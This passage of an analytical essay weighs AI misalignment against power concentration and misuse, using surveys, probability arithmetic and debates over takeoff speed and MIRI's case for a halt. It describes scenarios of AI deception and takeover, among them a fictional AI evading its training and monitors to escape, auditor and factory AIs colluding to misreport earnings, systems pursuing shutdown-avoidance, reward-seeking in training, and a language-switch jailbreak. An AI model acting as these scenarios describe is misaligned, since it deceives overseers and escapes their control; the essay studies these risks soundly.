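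Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their probability for this scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett warn that they may simply have come to see other scenarios as more likely, so the drop doesn't show that most of them had given up on the package. A researcher might at first give the *Superintelligence* scenario a 10% chance and all other AI catastrophes together another 10%. If an AI catastrophe happens, the chance that it follows this scenario is then 50%. If the researcher later raises the figure for the other catastrophes to 30%, that chance falls to 25%, although the researcher's opinion of fast takeoff hasn't changed.

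Most respondents were still worried about misalignment. Two other scenarios involved AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, but with several systems instead of one dominant AI. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined probability of 50%, with the rest going to war, misuse and other causes. Respondents weren't very sure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey came before ChatGPT, so it is better evidence of how the field had moved by 2020 than of what its members think now.

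Most AI researchers have bigger worries than misalignment. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected 4,260 usable responses from people who had written AI papers. Of the 3,718 who answered an open question about the one thing that worried them most, 3.4% named existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control, 3.9% power concentration, and 10.6% malicious use. Other common worries included misinformation and jobs.

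The 3% figure is compatible with the 5% median from 2023, because a researcher who gives AI a 5% chance of causing extinction might still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The survey was also conducted in June and July 2024, well before the break-in at OpenAI, and its response rate was only 7.6%. But the answers show that the ranking of dangers common among safety researchers was unusual among AI researchers generally. Different expectations of the technology may partly explain this. About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

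### Multiplying the beliefs

Critics of the package often point out that a long list of uncertain claims is unlikely to be true in full. Suppose somebody considers each of the five beliefs 60% likely. If the beliefs are independent, the probability that all five are true is

0.6^5 ≈ 0.08, or 8%.

So a person can find every belief more likely than not and still be fairly sure that at least one is false. But this changes if the beliefs have a common cause. Imagine that there is a 50% chance of living in a "hard world", where each belief has a 90% chance of being true, and a 50% chance of living in an easier one, where each has a 30% chance. Each belief is still 60% likely overall, since that is the average of 90% and 30%. But

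P(all five) = 0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.3^5 ≈ 0.30.

The joint probability has nearly quadrupled, although no single estimate has changed. The connection also affects what people should learn from new evidence.

| | Independent beliefs | Hard or easier world |
|---|---|---|
| All five are true | 8% | 30% |
| None is true | 1% | 8% |
| Probability of each other belief after one proves true | 60% | 75% |
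| Probability of each other belief after one proves false | 60% | 38% |

If the beliefs are independent, learning that takeoff will be slow doesn't change the probability of the others. In the second case, it suggests that the world is probably the easier kind, so the probability of each remaining belief falls from 60% to 38%. That drop is good news for anyone worried about AI, but the connection between the beliefs also makes it more likely that everything goes badly at once.

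To turn either joint probability into a probability of catastrophe, we would also need to know how likely catastrophe is when only some of the beliefs are true. Suppose catastrophe is 90% likely if all five are true and 20% likely otherwise. Its overall probability is then about 25% if the beliefs are independent and 41% in the hard-or-easier case. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out six premises that together lead to catastrophe, from the claim that powerful AI agents will become feasible by 2070 to the claim that AI disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying probabilities makes more sense here, as long as each premise's probability assumes that the earlier ones are true. The product still covers only catastrophes that happen in the way the premises describe.

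These calculations can't use survey correlations directly. Surveys show whether people who hold one belief tend to hold another, but the calculations depend on whether one belief being true makes another more likely to be true. If everybody learned the five beliefs from the same book, the beliefs could be almost perfectly correlated across people even if they concerned five unrelated facts.

The logical connections are a better guide, and they suggest two groups. Speed connects fast takeoff with a single decisive deployment and slow institutions, and sharp generalization is connected with the failure of current methods. If each group has its own 50% chance of being "hard", with the same 90% and 30% as before, then

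P(all five) = [(0.9^3 + 0.3^3) ÷ 2] × [(0.9^2 + 0.3^2) ÷ 2] ≈ 0.38 × 0.45 ≈ 0.17.

The exact figure means little, because the inputs are invented and the groups are not completely separate. But the grouping is plausible, and it implies that good evidence of a slow takeoff should make people more hopeful about institutions and about getting practice before the first critical try. Such evidence should do much less to reassure them that today's training methods give AI systems the right goals.

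## How the priority is calculated, and where each belief enters

Even a reliable joint probability for the five beliefs would not tell anyone what to work on next. The priority claim compares what extra effort would achieve against different risks, and a simple rule makes that comparison explicit. For each risk, the value of one more unit of effort is

value = p × L × t.

Here p is the probability of catastrophe by that route, L is the share of the future's value that such a catastrophe would destroy, and t is the fraction of the risk that one unit of effort removes. Misalignment comes first when p × L × t is larger for it than for any other risk. The unit can be any size, say a few hundred researcher-years, as long as it is the same for every risk.

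Nobody can measure these quantities well, and the rule treats the risks as separate when they aren't. The rule is only an illustration, but it helps show where a belief such as fast takeoff affects the ranking and where it doesn't.

### Where the rule comes from

The rule condenses the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, which effective altruists use to compare problems. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 for the group that became Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt devised a quantitative version in late 2014:

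good done per extra person = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person).

The units cancel, leaving the good that one extra person does. The first factor, importance, corresponds to p × L. The other two make up t, so t depends on how well a problem responds to effort and how many people already work on it.

Suppose a 1% increase in resources removes 0.1% of a risk. If 1,000 people work on it, one more person is a 0.1% increase and removes 0.01% of the risk. If 50 people work on it, one more is a 2% increase and removes 0.2%, twenty times as much. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains that people take the best opportunities first, so returns usually diminish as a field grows, most likely logarithmically. It also warns that a narrowly defined problem tends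 to look better than a broad one. For example, it would be unfair to compare one promising safeguard against military coups with all of alignment research.

### Two cases with invented numbers

In the first case, somebody holds fairly moderate views about AI.

| Risk | p | L | t | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.15 | 1 | 1% | 0.0015 |
| Power concentration | 0.05 | 0.7 | 2% | 0.0007 |
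| Misuse | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2% | 0.0003 |

Misalignment ranks first by about two to one, even though a unit of effort removes twice as large a share of either of the other risks. None of these numbers depends on a belief from the package. A 15% chance of catastrophe is compatible with a ten-year takeoff, training methods that usually work, several competing developers, and governments that respond late.

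The order would reverse if p for misalignment were below 7%, t for misalignment were below about 0.5%, or t for power concentration were above about 4.3%. The last is a serious possibility. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working on AI-driven power concentration. The philosopher William MacAskill has guessed that effective altruists and the AI safety community put 10 to 100 times as much quality-adjusted money and labour into AI safety as into power concentration. If crowding alone determined t, even the lower ratio would raise t for power concentration to 10% and its value to 0.0035, well above the value for misalignment. In a survey of only 16 people at a summit on existential security, MacAskill found that they would rather assign a highly capable person to power concentration than to misalignment.

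But crowding isn't the only factor. Courts, legislatures and journalists already work against tyranny in general, and extra direct effort achieves less when other people have tried many of the promising approaches. 80,000 Hours also thinks clumsy work on power concentration could backfire by giving ambitious people ideas or starting a scramble for power. For now it advises most people to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. These considerations could reduce a tenfold advantage to twofold, but nobody has shown that they do. So a person can reach the priority claim without the package, but needs a view about t that others could reasonably reject.

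For an individual, a twofold difference may not matter much. 80,000 Hours thinks the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median person. So someone who would be excellent at preventing coups but mediocre at alignment research should probably work on preventing coups.

In the second case, somebody thinks catastrophe from misalignment is 90% likely and that technical research can do almost nothing about it.

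| Work | p | L | t | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work on misalignment | 0.9 | 1 | 0.03% | 0.00027 |
| Work on power concentration | 0.03 | 0.7 | 2% | 0.00042 |
| Work on misuse | 0.02 | 0.5 | 2% | 0.0002 |
| Work towards a halt | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.0045 |

Misalignment is six times as likely to cause a catastrophe as in the moderate case, but technical work on it is worth less than a fifth of what it was in that case, and less than work on power concentration. Work towards a halt is worth more than ten times as much as either. Since a halt is also a way to prevent misaligned AI from taking over, the priority claim still holds, but diplomats and campaigners would do most of the work.

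With these figures, a unit of work on misalignment beats a unit of work on power concentration if it removes more than about 0.047% of the misalignment risk. A pessimist who thinks a unit of technical work removes 0.1% should therefore still prefer it to work on power concentration, but one who thinks neither technical work nor a campaign for a halt can reach 0.047% should work on something else.

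A t as low as 0.03% is possible, but it is a strong claim to make about a young field. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that tractability, in Cotton-Barratt's narrower sense, varies less between problems than importance or neglectedness does. If each doubling of resources solves 10% of an ordinary problem, a problem ten times less tractable needs ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10%. Problems that seem at all tractable therefore tend to fall within about a hundredfold range. The fall from 1% in the moderate case to 0.03% here is 33-fold, which is within that range. But Forethought's researchers say they were once very sceptical about the tractability of work on AI takeover, and that events proved them wrong.

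### Which terms each belief moves

The table gives the likely direction of each belief's effect, compared with rejecting that belief.

| Belief | p, misalignment | p, power concentration | p, misuse | t, work on misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | higher | higher | unclear | higher for early work |
| Sharp generalization without alignment | higher | lower | little change | lower for work on today's models |
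| Current methods not enough | higher | lower | little change | higher or lower |
| One decisive deployment | higher | higher if one project leads | little change | higher for work done beforehand |
| Slow institutions | higher | higher | higher | lower for policy, perhaps higher for technical work |

Fast takeoff makes misalignment more dangerous partly because many safety plans use weaker, trusted models to train and monitor stronger ones. The Forethought research note *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* points out that these plans work less well when capabilities rise quickly. Fast takeoff also makes it easier for people to seize power. In episode 46 of Filan's podcast *AXRP* (2025), Tom Davidson explained that a ruler who controls powerful AI and denies it to opponents could outmanoeuvre them in the long political struggle that usually precedes the end of a democracy. A rapid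 takeoff could give the leading project that advantage. Davidson also thinks a coup might need only about 10% of military AI systems to be secretly loyal to its leader, if the rest were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

One contributor to the research note on timelines guessed the risk of a coup in the United States, assuming that the country dominates AI and that no AI takes over. The guess was 22% if AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 10% if that happens in 2035, and 7% if it happens in 2045. These figures compare dates, not takeoff speeds, but according to the note, takeoff is likely to be faster if it comes sooner.

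Someone who becomes convinced of fast takeoff therefore can't assume that misalignment has moved up the ranking. If fast takeoff doubles both probabilities in the moderate case, the order stays the same. If it triples the chance of power concentration and raises the chance of a misalignment catastrophe by only a fifth, power concentration ranks higher, at 0.0021 to 0.0018. The chance of power concentration also may not rise steadily with the speed of takeoff. A takeoff lasting a few days would leave little time to plan a coup, whereas one lasting a year or two might give a few well-placed people enough time to plan one and a legislature too little time to stop them.

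The effect of takeoff speed on misuse is less clear. A fast takeoff gives defenders less time to prepare. A slow one could prolong the period when AI can help cause a pandemic but can't yet do much to prevent one.

Takeoff speed also changes how much a safety-minded researcher can contribute. Buck Shlegeris argued in 2022 that in a fast takeoff, the risk of AI takeover never looks much more obvious than it did then. People motivated by existential risk would therefore do most of the alignment research that ever happens, and they would work much as specialists in other fields do, by picking technical problems and trying to solve them. In a slow takeoff, many of the problems would appear first in weaker AI systems, and companies would put a lot of people to work on them. Safety-minded researchers would then have to predict which problems the companies would neglect. Shlegeris had come to think,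 for example, that companies would use AI models to help evaluate other models even if nobody in the safety community proposed it.

With logarithmic returns, one more researcher among 1,000 removes ten times as much risk as one more among 10,000. So on Shlegeris's argument, fast takeoff raises t for people who start early. One commenter objected that companies will train their systems to conceal problems, so the danger may not look obvious in a slow takeoff either. Shlegeris replied that people who use slightly misaligned systems every day will notice, and that small catastrophes would help make the danger obvious. The alarm that followed the OpenAI break-in fits his reply, but the objection still applies to any problem that training hides well. Another commenter pointed out that some research takes years no matter how many people work on it, which is a reason to start early even if takeoff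 will be slow.

A fast takeoff would raise t for early work on power concentration, as it does for early work on misalignment, because few outsiders would have time to prepare against a coup.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also want technical researchers to concentrate on the case of a fast takeoff, but they think it would be a mistake to base overall strategy on that case. Strategic decisions can affect how fast takeoff will be, and anyone who assumes it will be fast will overlook the chance to slow it down, which could reduce several risks at once.

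Sharp generalization and inadequate alignment methods do more to separate the risks, because they make misalignment more likely and AI less useful to a would-be dictator. 80,000 Hours notes that people who want power may hesitate to use AI for a coup if they fear it will turn on them. The opposite beliefs imply that misalignment is less likely and that AI is more useful to such people.

The effect of these two beliefs on t is harder to predict. If good behaviour doesn't carry over to new situations, work on the behaviour of today's models will remove less of the risk, and theory or a halt may become more attractive. If today's methods fall short in ways that more research could fix, t may be high. Low tractability counts against alignment research, but the difficulty of the whole problem doesn't imply that tractability is low.

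The belief in one decisive deployment raises p for misalignment because people wouldn't get to correct a fatal mistake. It also makes early safety work more valuable, since the work has to come before that deployment to do any good. If one project is also far ahead of the rest, a safety team there can influence most of the risk by itself, whereas with ten projects at the frontier somebody would have to persuade all ten. But that lead would also let the project's leaders use AI that nobody else could match, which raises the chance of power concentration.

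Slow institutions make all three risks worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical decade containing a century's worth of events, in which the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Leaders under that pressure would also handle an engineered pandemic or an attempted coup badly. So doubt about institutions is a reason to prioritise misalignment over the other two risks only if institutions are especially bad at dealing with misalignment, for instance because they can't tell whether a model is aligned.

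It does affect who else will help. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* calculates that, if Americans value their own lives at about $10 million each, as the government assumes, they should together be willing to pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1% chance that everyone in the country dies. Effective institutions would spend some of that money on safety research, and each existing researcher would then matter less. If institutions don't, alignment remains neglected and technical work keeps a higher t, but work towards a halt is less likely to succeed because it can only succeed through those institutions.

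### Rule by people and rule by AI

The two cases set L at 1 for misalignment and 0.7 for power concentration, which assumes that rule by AI would be worthless and rule by a few people would preserve 30% of the future's value. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, however, Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, assuming that a takeover has already happened.

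Davidson argues that evolution often rewarded human selfishness and cruelty, and that ordinary life still does to some extent. Developers, he says, mostly try to reward AI for being helpful and honest, and they can watch it far more closely than any society watches its citizens. He therefore expects AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

But an AI that has seized power isn't an average AI, because its alignment training has at least partly failed. We also know much less about the range of possible AI values than about human ones, so the worst AI could be far worse than the worst human. Davidson replies that a decision to seize power depends more on an AI's willingness to cooperate and respect the law than on its long-term goals, so training could fail to make it accept human control and still give it fairly good values. Human usurpers would be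 unusual too, since they are more likely than most people to be ruthless or narcissistic. They are also more likely than AI to be sadistic or vengeful. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, though the human could ask AI for advice.

Davidson acknowledges that future training may rely much more on automated tasks, which reward habits such as using resources efficiently and doing nothing that the task doesn't require. An AI with mainly those drives could fill the future with activity worth almost nothing to anybody. OpenAI's o3 became more reward-seeking during this kind of training, which is a reason to take his caveat seriously. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that people there had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover was probably better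 in expectation.

Extinction isn't certain under AI rule either. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not, and perhaps 80% likely or more, that humans would survive past 2100 if AI disempowered them. Present-day civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so an AI with even a slight reason to keep people alive could do so with a tiny share of them. Another participant in the same discussion found the arguments for extinction quite compelling. Even if people survived, L could be close to 1, because most of the future's value may depend on what happens to the resources not used to keep them alive.

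Estimates for human rule vary widely too. 80,000 Hours allows that a completely secure and enormously rich ruler might let everybody live well and would have less reason to repress them. But the Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. A dictator who no longer needed human labour wouldn't have to fear strikes, and a government run by AI could preserve the dictator's values long after their death.

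These disagreements change the ranking less easily than disagreements about t. In the moderate case, with L at 0.7 for power concentration, misalignment stays first unless its L falls below about 0.47. If rule by a few people would destroy all the future's value, that threshold rises to about 0.67. Someone could reasonably put L for misalignment below either threshold, but a tenfold error in t is easier to make than a twofold error in L.

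### When one risk affects another

The blog post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) treats misuse, misalignment and power concentration as families of scenarios that can overlap. One risk can also prevent another. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar say that coups are comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected. They add in their summary that the case for preventing coups would be strong even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover.

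A commenter objected that preventing coups could do harm, because a human takeover might end the race that makes AI takeover likely. If a human takeover destroys 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover destroys all of it, the human takeover is the better outcome whenever the chance of AI takeover would otherwise exceed 10%.

One reply was that a coup leader has to trust AI to seize power and then hand it to them. If the AI does so, alignment was probably going well, and AI takeover was unlikely anyway. Others pointed out that a misaligned AI might keep a human figurehead for as long as one was useful, and that a coup in one country wouldn't necessarily end an international race. The objection would also apply to the pessimistic case, since an outcome with an L of 0.7 is better than a 90% chance of losing everything. But most people that pessimistic think nobody, including a coup leader,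 could control a superintelligence.

A single project can also reduce several risks. Audits that look for hidden goals can catch an AI scheming for itself or one that is secretly loyal to a chief executive, and better computer security makes it harder for anyone to tamper with training. A project's value is therefore the sum of p × L × t over all the risks it affects, where t is negative for any risk it makes worse. Using the moderate probabilities, suppose an audit programme removes 0.8% of the misalignment risk and 1% of the power-concentration risk. Its value is

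0.15 × 1 × 0.008 + 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.00155,

slightly more than work that removes 1% of the misalignment risk and does nothing else. Alignment work that makes AI a better tool for tyrants scores lower. If it removes 1% of the misalignment risk and increases the risk of power concentration by 1%, its value falls from 0.0015 to 0.00115, which is still more than the 0.0007 for work on power concentration.

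Some people also expect aligned superintelligence to solve all the other problems, which would make alignment work much more valuable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues against this view. Some dangers will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and agreements to share power are feasible only while several parties still have power to bargain with. Also, an AI perfectly aligned with a would-be dictator would solve the dictator's problems before anyone else's.

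The rule also leaves out the condition of the world being saved. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* gives an example with two equally likely worlds. In the well-run one, the future achieves 19% of its potential if people avoid catastrophe, and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run one, the figures are 1% and 38%. Averaged over the two worlds, a future without catastrophe achieves 10% of its potential. But when somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that this is the badly run world, so the expected figure is 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe is then worth about a fifth as much as it would be if the figure were 10%. Work against coups should face a similar discount, because a country on the verge of a coup is probably badly run too. The ranking changes only if the discount is much larger for one risk than for the other.

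## Dropping the beliefs one at a time

Under the p × L × t rule, a person can reject all five beliefs and still put misalignment first, but those examples used invented numbers. The positions people actually hold are a better test. Several well-known researchers reject some of the beliefs and remain very worried about misalignment, and their arguments with MIRI show how much the priority depends on each belief.

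### Slow takeoff with many systems

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes two ways for people to lose control of the future without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a single dominant system. In the first, companies and governments gradually hand over policing, logistics and management to AI systems, which they train on whatever they can measure. A system trained to reduce reported crime might do so by making crime harder to report. As the systems get better at hitting such targets, people's real wishes have less influence on what happens. People end up deciding little, even though AI never stages a takeover and humanity may survive.

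In the second scenario, training happens to produce systems with a goal unrelated to their work, such as avoiding shutdown. They behave well as long as this brings them influence. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack weakens society, automated systems fail in a rapid cascade, and people never regain control. This happens before any intelligence explosion.

The first story also doesn't require a sharp left turn. In it, the systems' goals carry over from training to the wider world, as their skills do, but those goals were wrong from the start.

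Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared these two stories with five other well-known takeover scenarios. AI makes a sudden leap in only two of the seven. In one of those, several systems become superintelligent within months of each other and divide up the Earth between them, so even a fast takeoff can have more than one winner. In another scenario, progress is gradual but one AI still wins, because it keeps buying more hardware and putting more resources into improving itself.

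Clarke and Martin also noticed that slow scenarios, unlike fast ones, need an explanation for why people keep deploying dangerous systems for years. The usual explanation is commercial or military competition, together with a poor response to warnings. Someone who drops the belief in fast takeoff therefore tends to rely more on the belief that institutions will fail.

A slow takeoff does little to weaken the priority claim, since both of Christiano's stories end in a permanent loss of control to misaligned AI. Near-certainty about that outcome is harder to defend, because people would have to keep making the same kind of mistake for years. The halt claim is also weaker, because a society with that much time could instead restrict particular uses of AI or stop training it on bad measures, though it would have to notice the problem first.

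### Whether near-certainty needs a jump

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that their case depends on takeoff speed, and this became one of the main disputes over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who reviewed the book, summarised its argument in eight steps. The first four are that somebody will eventually build superintelligence, that its mind will be alien, that training it to be nice won't work, and that nearly any goal will give it reasons to seek power. The fifth is that people have only one chance to get its values right. The last three are that extinction is near-certain, that a worldwide halt is needed, and that governments that aren't convinced should at least build the means to halt later.

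In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier (2025) objected that the claim about having only one chance assumes a discontinuity in AI progress, which the book barely discusses. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people can learn from existing systems and will get more than one shot. Yudkowsky had responded to an earlier version of the review by saying that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. Collier disagreed. She found it very hard to believe that doom is certain, or that every attempt to prevent it must fail, without "some radical discontinuity".

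Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, defends the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He goes through Wildeford's steps and finds that at least the first four have nothing to do with takeoff speed. To explain the claim that humanity gets only one chance, he compares superintelligence to a newly detected killer asteroid. People already have spacecraft and know a lot that would help deflect it, but if they miss, everyone dies. He thinks today's alignment research is similarly relevant but insufficient.

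Harms also points out that the takeover story in the middle of the book deliberately features an AI that can't improve itself much until after humanity has lost control. The argument also doesn't depend on there being only one AI. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they could have told the story with thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting until a change of strategy would succeed.

The asteroid example is a good answer to the claim that gradual progress gives people several chances. But people can have only one chance and still be likely to succeed, as with Carlsmith's bottle of water, and the claim in the book's title is true only if they are almost sure to fail.

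Collier made a similar point in reply. She admitted she had been wrong to say the book's argument depended on a full intelligence explosion, but she still thought it needed a radical discontinuity. She would have agreed with a book arguing that there is an unacceptably high chance that everyone dies. She thinks gradual progress gives people a real chance, but she doesn't claim that it makes them safe.

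### The AI in the story

Much of the argument was about Sable, the AI in the book's takeover story. Its engineers set it to think for sixteen hours overnight. It works out that it could acquire new skills, finds a way around its trained resistance to escaping, and starts planning to take over the world. Collier saw this as the kind of jump that Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't need.

One commenter replied that Sable's thoughts aren't new. The book mentions that models were thinking about how to avoid retraining as early as 2024, and Sable is the first one clever enough to succeed. Its abilities come from three technical advances, which the commenter considered about normal for one generation of models. Another commenter conceded that it is a convenient coincidence for Sable's new way of thinking to make it more capable and defeat its monitors at the same moment, but thought the story would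 still work without the coincidence. For example, a model with a humourless overseer might develop a sense of humour, and the overseer would keep reading its sarcastic thoughts literally.

Real safeguards have failed in much this way. AI companies trained early chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users were still getting around the training by asking in Portuguese. Collier accepted that such failures are a good reason to expect more, but noted that many supervision techniques have worked. That seems right, and this mixed record suggests a serious risk. To reach near-certainty, Yudkowsky and Soares must also claim that a superintelligence is different enough to break every safeguard. Collier thought they supported this claim mainly by calling AI's abilities "deep" and the safeguards "shallow".

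She also questioned whether a misaligned superintelligence would win. The book's story relies on advanced bioengineering, and the biologists she consulted were extremely sceptical that anyone could do it without many slow rounds of experiments. AI might surpass human experts in many abilities and still be unable to defeat humanity alone. Kraus likewise lists the AI's chances of success as an unsettled question, separate from the difficulty of alignment, and suggests that tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories could lower them. None of the five beliefs covers this, so a person could hold all five and still reject near-certainty because they think takeovers are hard.

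### A world much like today's

Shlegeris noticed that Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, and sometimes leave out the condition. He has a lot of sympathy with the conditional claim, but argued that they need an extra premise to drop the condition.

One possible premise is that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's, either because it comes very soon or because weaker AI changes little beforehand. Shlegeris used to argue this way, until he changed his mind about takeoff speeds. He doesn't think Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this premise, since they don't commit to a date. The other possible premise is that the world may be very different by then, with decades of experience and powerful AI assistants, but that this won't change the outcome. He thinks they believe this but offer almost no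 support for it in the book.

Kraus had a related complaint, that Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by the end of its training, yet the story has no meaningful AI regulation, Sable's developers do no real safety testing, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. AI did help to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but a lawsuit, an investigation and the White House accord had all followed the July break-in. People were much more alert than in the story, though the agents had still broken into other companies.

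The near-certainty claim, as defined here, is conditional on somebody building superintelligence soon and with current methods, so it doesn't strictly require a fast takeoff. But the longer takeoff lasts, the less likely that condition is to hold, because by the end developers will be using methods that don't exist yet. Fast takeoff therefore matters mostly for turning the conditional claim into a forecast that everyone will die.

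### Three years of near-human AI

In the discussion under *The Problem*, Harms asked whether the essay's message would change if people had three years to work with near-human AI before it became clearly superintelligent. One critic answered that this would make the analysis much more complicated and takeover seem about three times less likely. Near-human systems could do alignment research, as well as dangerous work that nobody would want to entrust to a superintelligence.

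A participant who had worked on the essay replied that the advice would stay the same. They doubted that anyone could predict much about the window, and thought the hopes attached to it were far-fetched. These hopes were that interpretability might suddenly be transformed, that weakly superhuman AI might solve alignment, or that the AIs might turn out just kind enough to keep some people alive. The participant argued that if one failed, the others probably would too, so having many of them added little, and that it made more sense to steer towards a pause.

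The critic agreed that the advice might be the same but wanted the essay to mention the window. The critic argued that if a country might be invaded on its east or west coast, and needs a bigger army either way, a writer still shouldn't tell readers that the invasion will come in the east. The defender thought the request was more like shouting that an invasion is coming and being asked to add that a landing in the west would be moderately less bad.

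Greenblatt didn't accept doom as the natural starting point. He saw about a 35% chance that AI would not scheme until some time after it had outclassed the best human experts and that people would have enough time to hand alignment research over to such systems successfully. These hopes are also correlated, but he considered their combination the most likely single outcome.

The effect of a threefold reduction on a person's priorities depends on their starting estimate. A 90% chance of takeover falls to 30%, which is still high enough to put misalignment first on most assumptions. A 15% estimate that hasn't already allowed for a window falls to 5%. In the moderate example from the previous section, misalignment loses first place below 7%, so a long window could change the priority of someone with moderate views, but it is less likely to change a pessimist's.

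MIRI's answer is consistent. Anyone who finds a 30% risk intolerable, and doesn't trust people to use the three years well, can still call for a halt. But they should then argue that the risk is intolerable and hard to reduce by other means, and drop the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain.

### If alignment is hard but not hopeless

Christiano is the clearest example of someone who rejects most of the pessimism about alignment but still worries about misalignment. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he writes that AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that this is much more likely than people destroying themselves with physical technologies. He therefore ranks misalignment well above at least one large class of misuse, such as engineered pandemics. He also thinks relatively few researchers work effectively on the technical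 problems that matter most, and that social and political pressure pushes people to talk about how AI shifts power instead. Together, these views make a fair case for the priority claim, though he doesn't directly compare misalignment with a dictator's use of AI.

His research focuses on cases where almost everything goes wrong, but he expects much of humanity's chance of survival to come from easier ones. Several different approaches to alignment might work, so if one failed, another could still succeed.

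Shlegeris is more worried. In 2026 he put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. If takeover happens, he mostly agrees with Greenblatt, who guesses that about half of the people then alive would die and that there is a 25% chance of human extinction in the following 300 years. Multiplying gives

0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09,

or about a 9% chance that a takeover in the next decade leads to extinction. This is a terrible risk, and Shlegeris has made reducing it his career. It is also about a tenth of what MIRI's research leadership expects without an aggressive policy response.

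MacAskill gives a wider range for the risk of AI takeover. In the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Bensinger, 2025), he calls the risk high but not extremely high, perhaps 1 to 40%. He wants an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, pursuing many technical and political measures that each help a bit, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. He believes Christiano, Greenblatt and Shlegeris have broadly the same strategy in mind.

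MacAskill criticised the book on social media, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI took him to be asking governments to sit back. MacAskill denied this. He supports government monitoring of computing power and wants the option of slowing AI down. But he can't see how anyone could be so confident that only a worldwide moratorium makes a difference and that all other work, including work done with the help of near-human AI, will be insufficient.

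One commenter answered that the burden of proof should lie with those who think other work will be enough. The commenter wanted the risk brought down to about 0.1% and doubted the easier measures would get it below 50%. Bensinger thought slower progress would help only as much as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

If each small measure independently removes a tenth of the remaining risk, ten of them reduce a 20% risk to about 7%. Reducing it to 0.1% would take about fifty. So MacAskill can be right that his approach does a great deal of good, and someone who demands a risk of 0.1% can still say it isn't adequate.

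The halt claim therefore depends on both how much risk there is and how much a person would accept. MacAskill notes that somebody could consistently believe that the chance of ruin is 10% and that only a global moratorium would reduce it, though he knows of nobody who does. Near-certainty of ruin can support the halt claim, but so can a low tolerance for risk combined with doubt about every other measure.

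MacAskill worries that MIRI's message may draw people away from easier measures, encourage governments to centralise AI development in a way that makes a human takeover more likely, or persuade people that the situation is hopeless. He describes a conversation with somebody who took AI takeover seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety, but equated "AI safety" with stopping AI and dismissed it as dumb. This is one anecdote, and MacAskill says he is agnostic about whether MIRI's campaign does more good than harm.

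By the end, the two sides disagreed less about policy than the exchange had suggested. Although he was defending a book with an absolute title, Bensinger said that agreement on the need for monitoring and the option of a halt mattered far more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20 to 50% or higher. This suggests that some MIRI staff don't think their policy requires near-certainty.

### If institutions respond

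Suppose instead that governments and companies act promptly whenever AI causes visible harm. One of the scenarios that Clarke and Martin compare, also by Christiano, describes such a society. An AI that runs a factory colludes with the AI that audits it, and the two falsely report excellent earnings. People discover the fraud, correct the systems and improve their oversight, and they do the same after each later accident. Christiano says that society handles AI more competently in this story than he expects, and that alignment is somewhat harder.

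The scenario still ends in catastrophe. The systems' real aim is for everything to look good to the people who evaluate them, so each correction mainly removes the kinds of deception that people can detect. Eventually the systems seize the sensors and records that people rely on. Responding quickly to accidents is not enough here, because somebody has to recognise that the accidents have a common cause and work out what to do about it.

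Regulation of this kind depends on earlier work on misalignment. A law that requires developers to show that a model is aligned accomplishes little without a test that a deceptive model would fail. The White House accord calls for outside evaluators, who can do a useful job only because groups like METR had already spent years studying how to test dangerous models. So if institutions are competent, some work on misalignment becomes more valuable, because governments will use the results.

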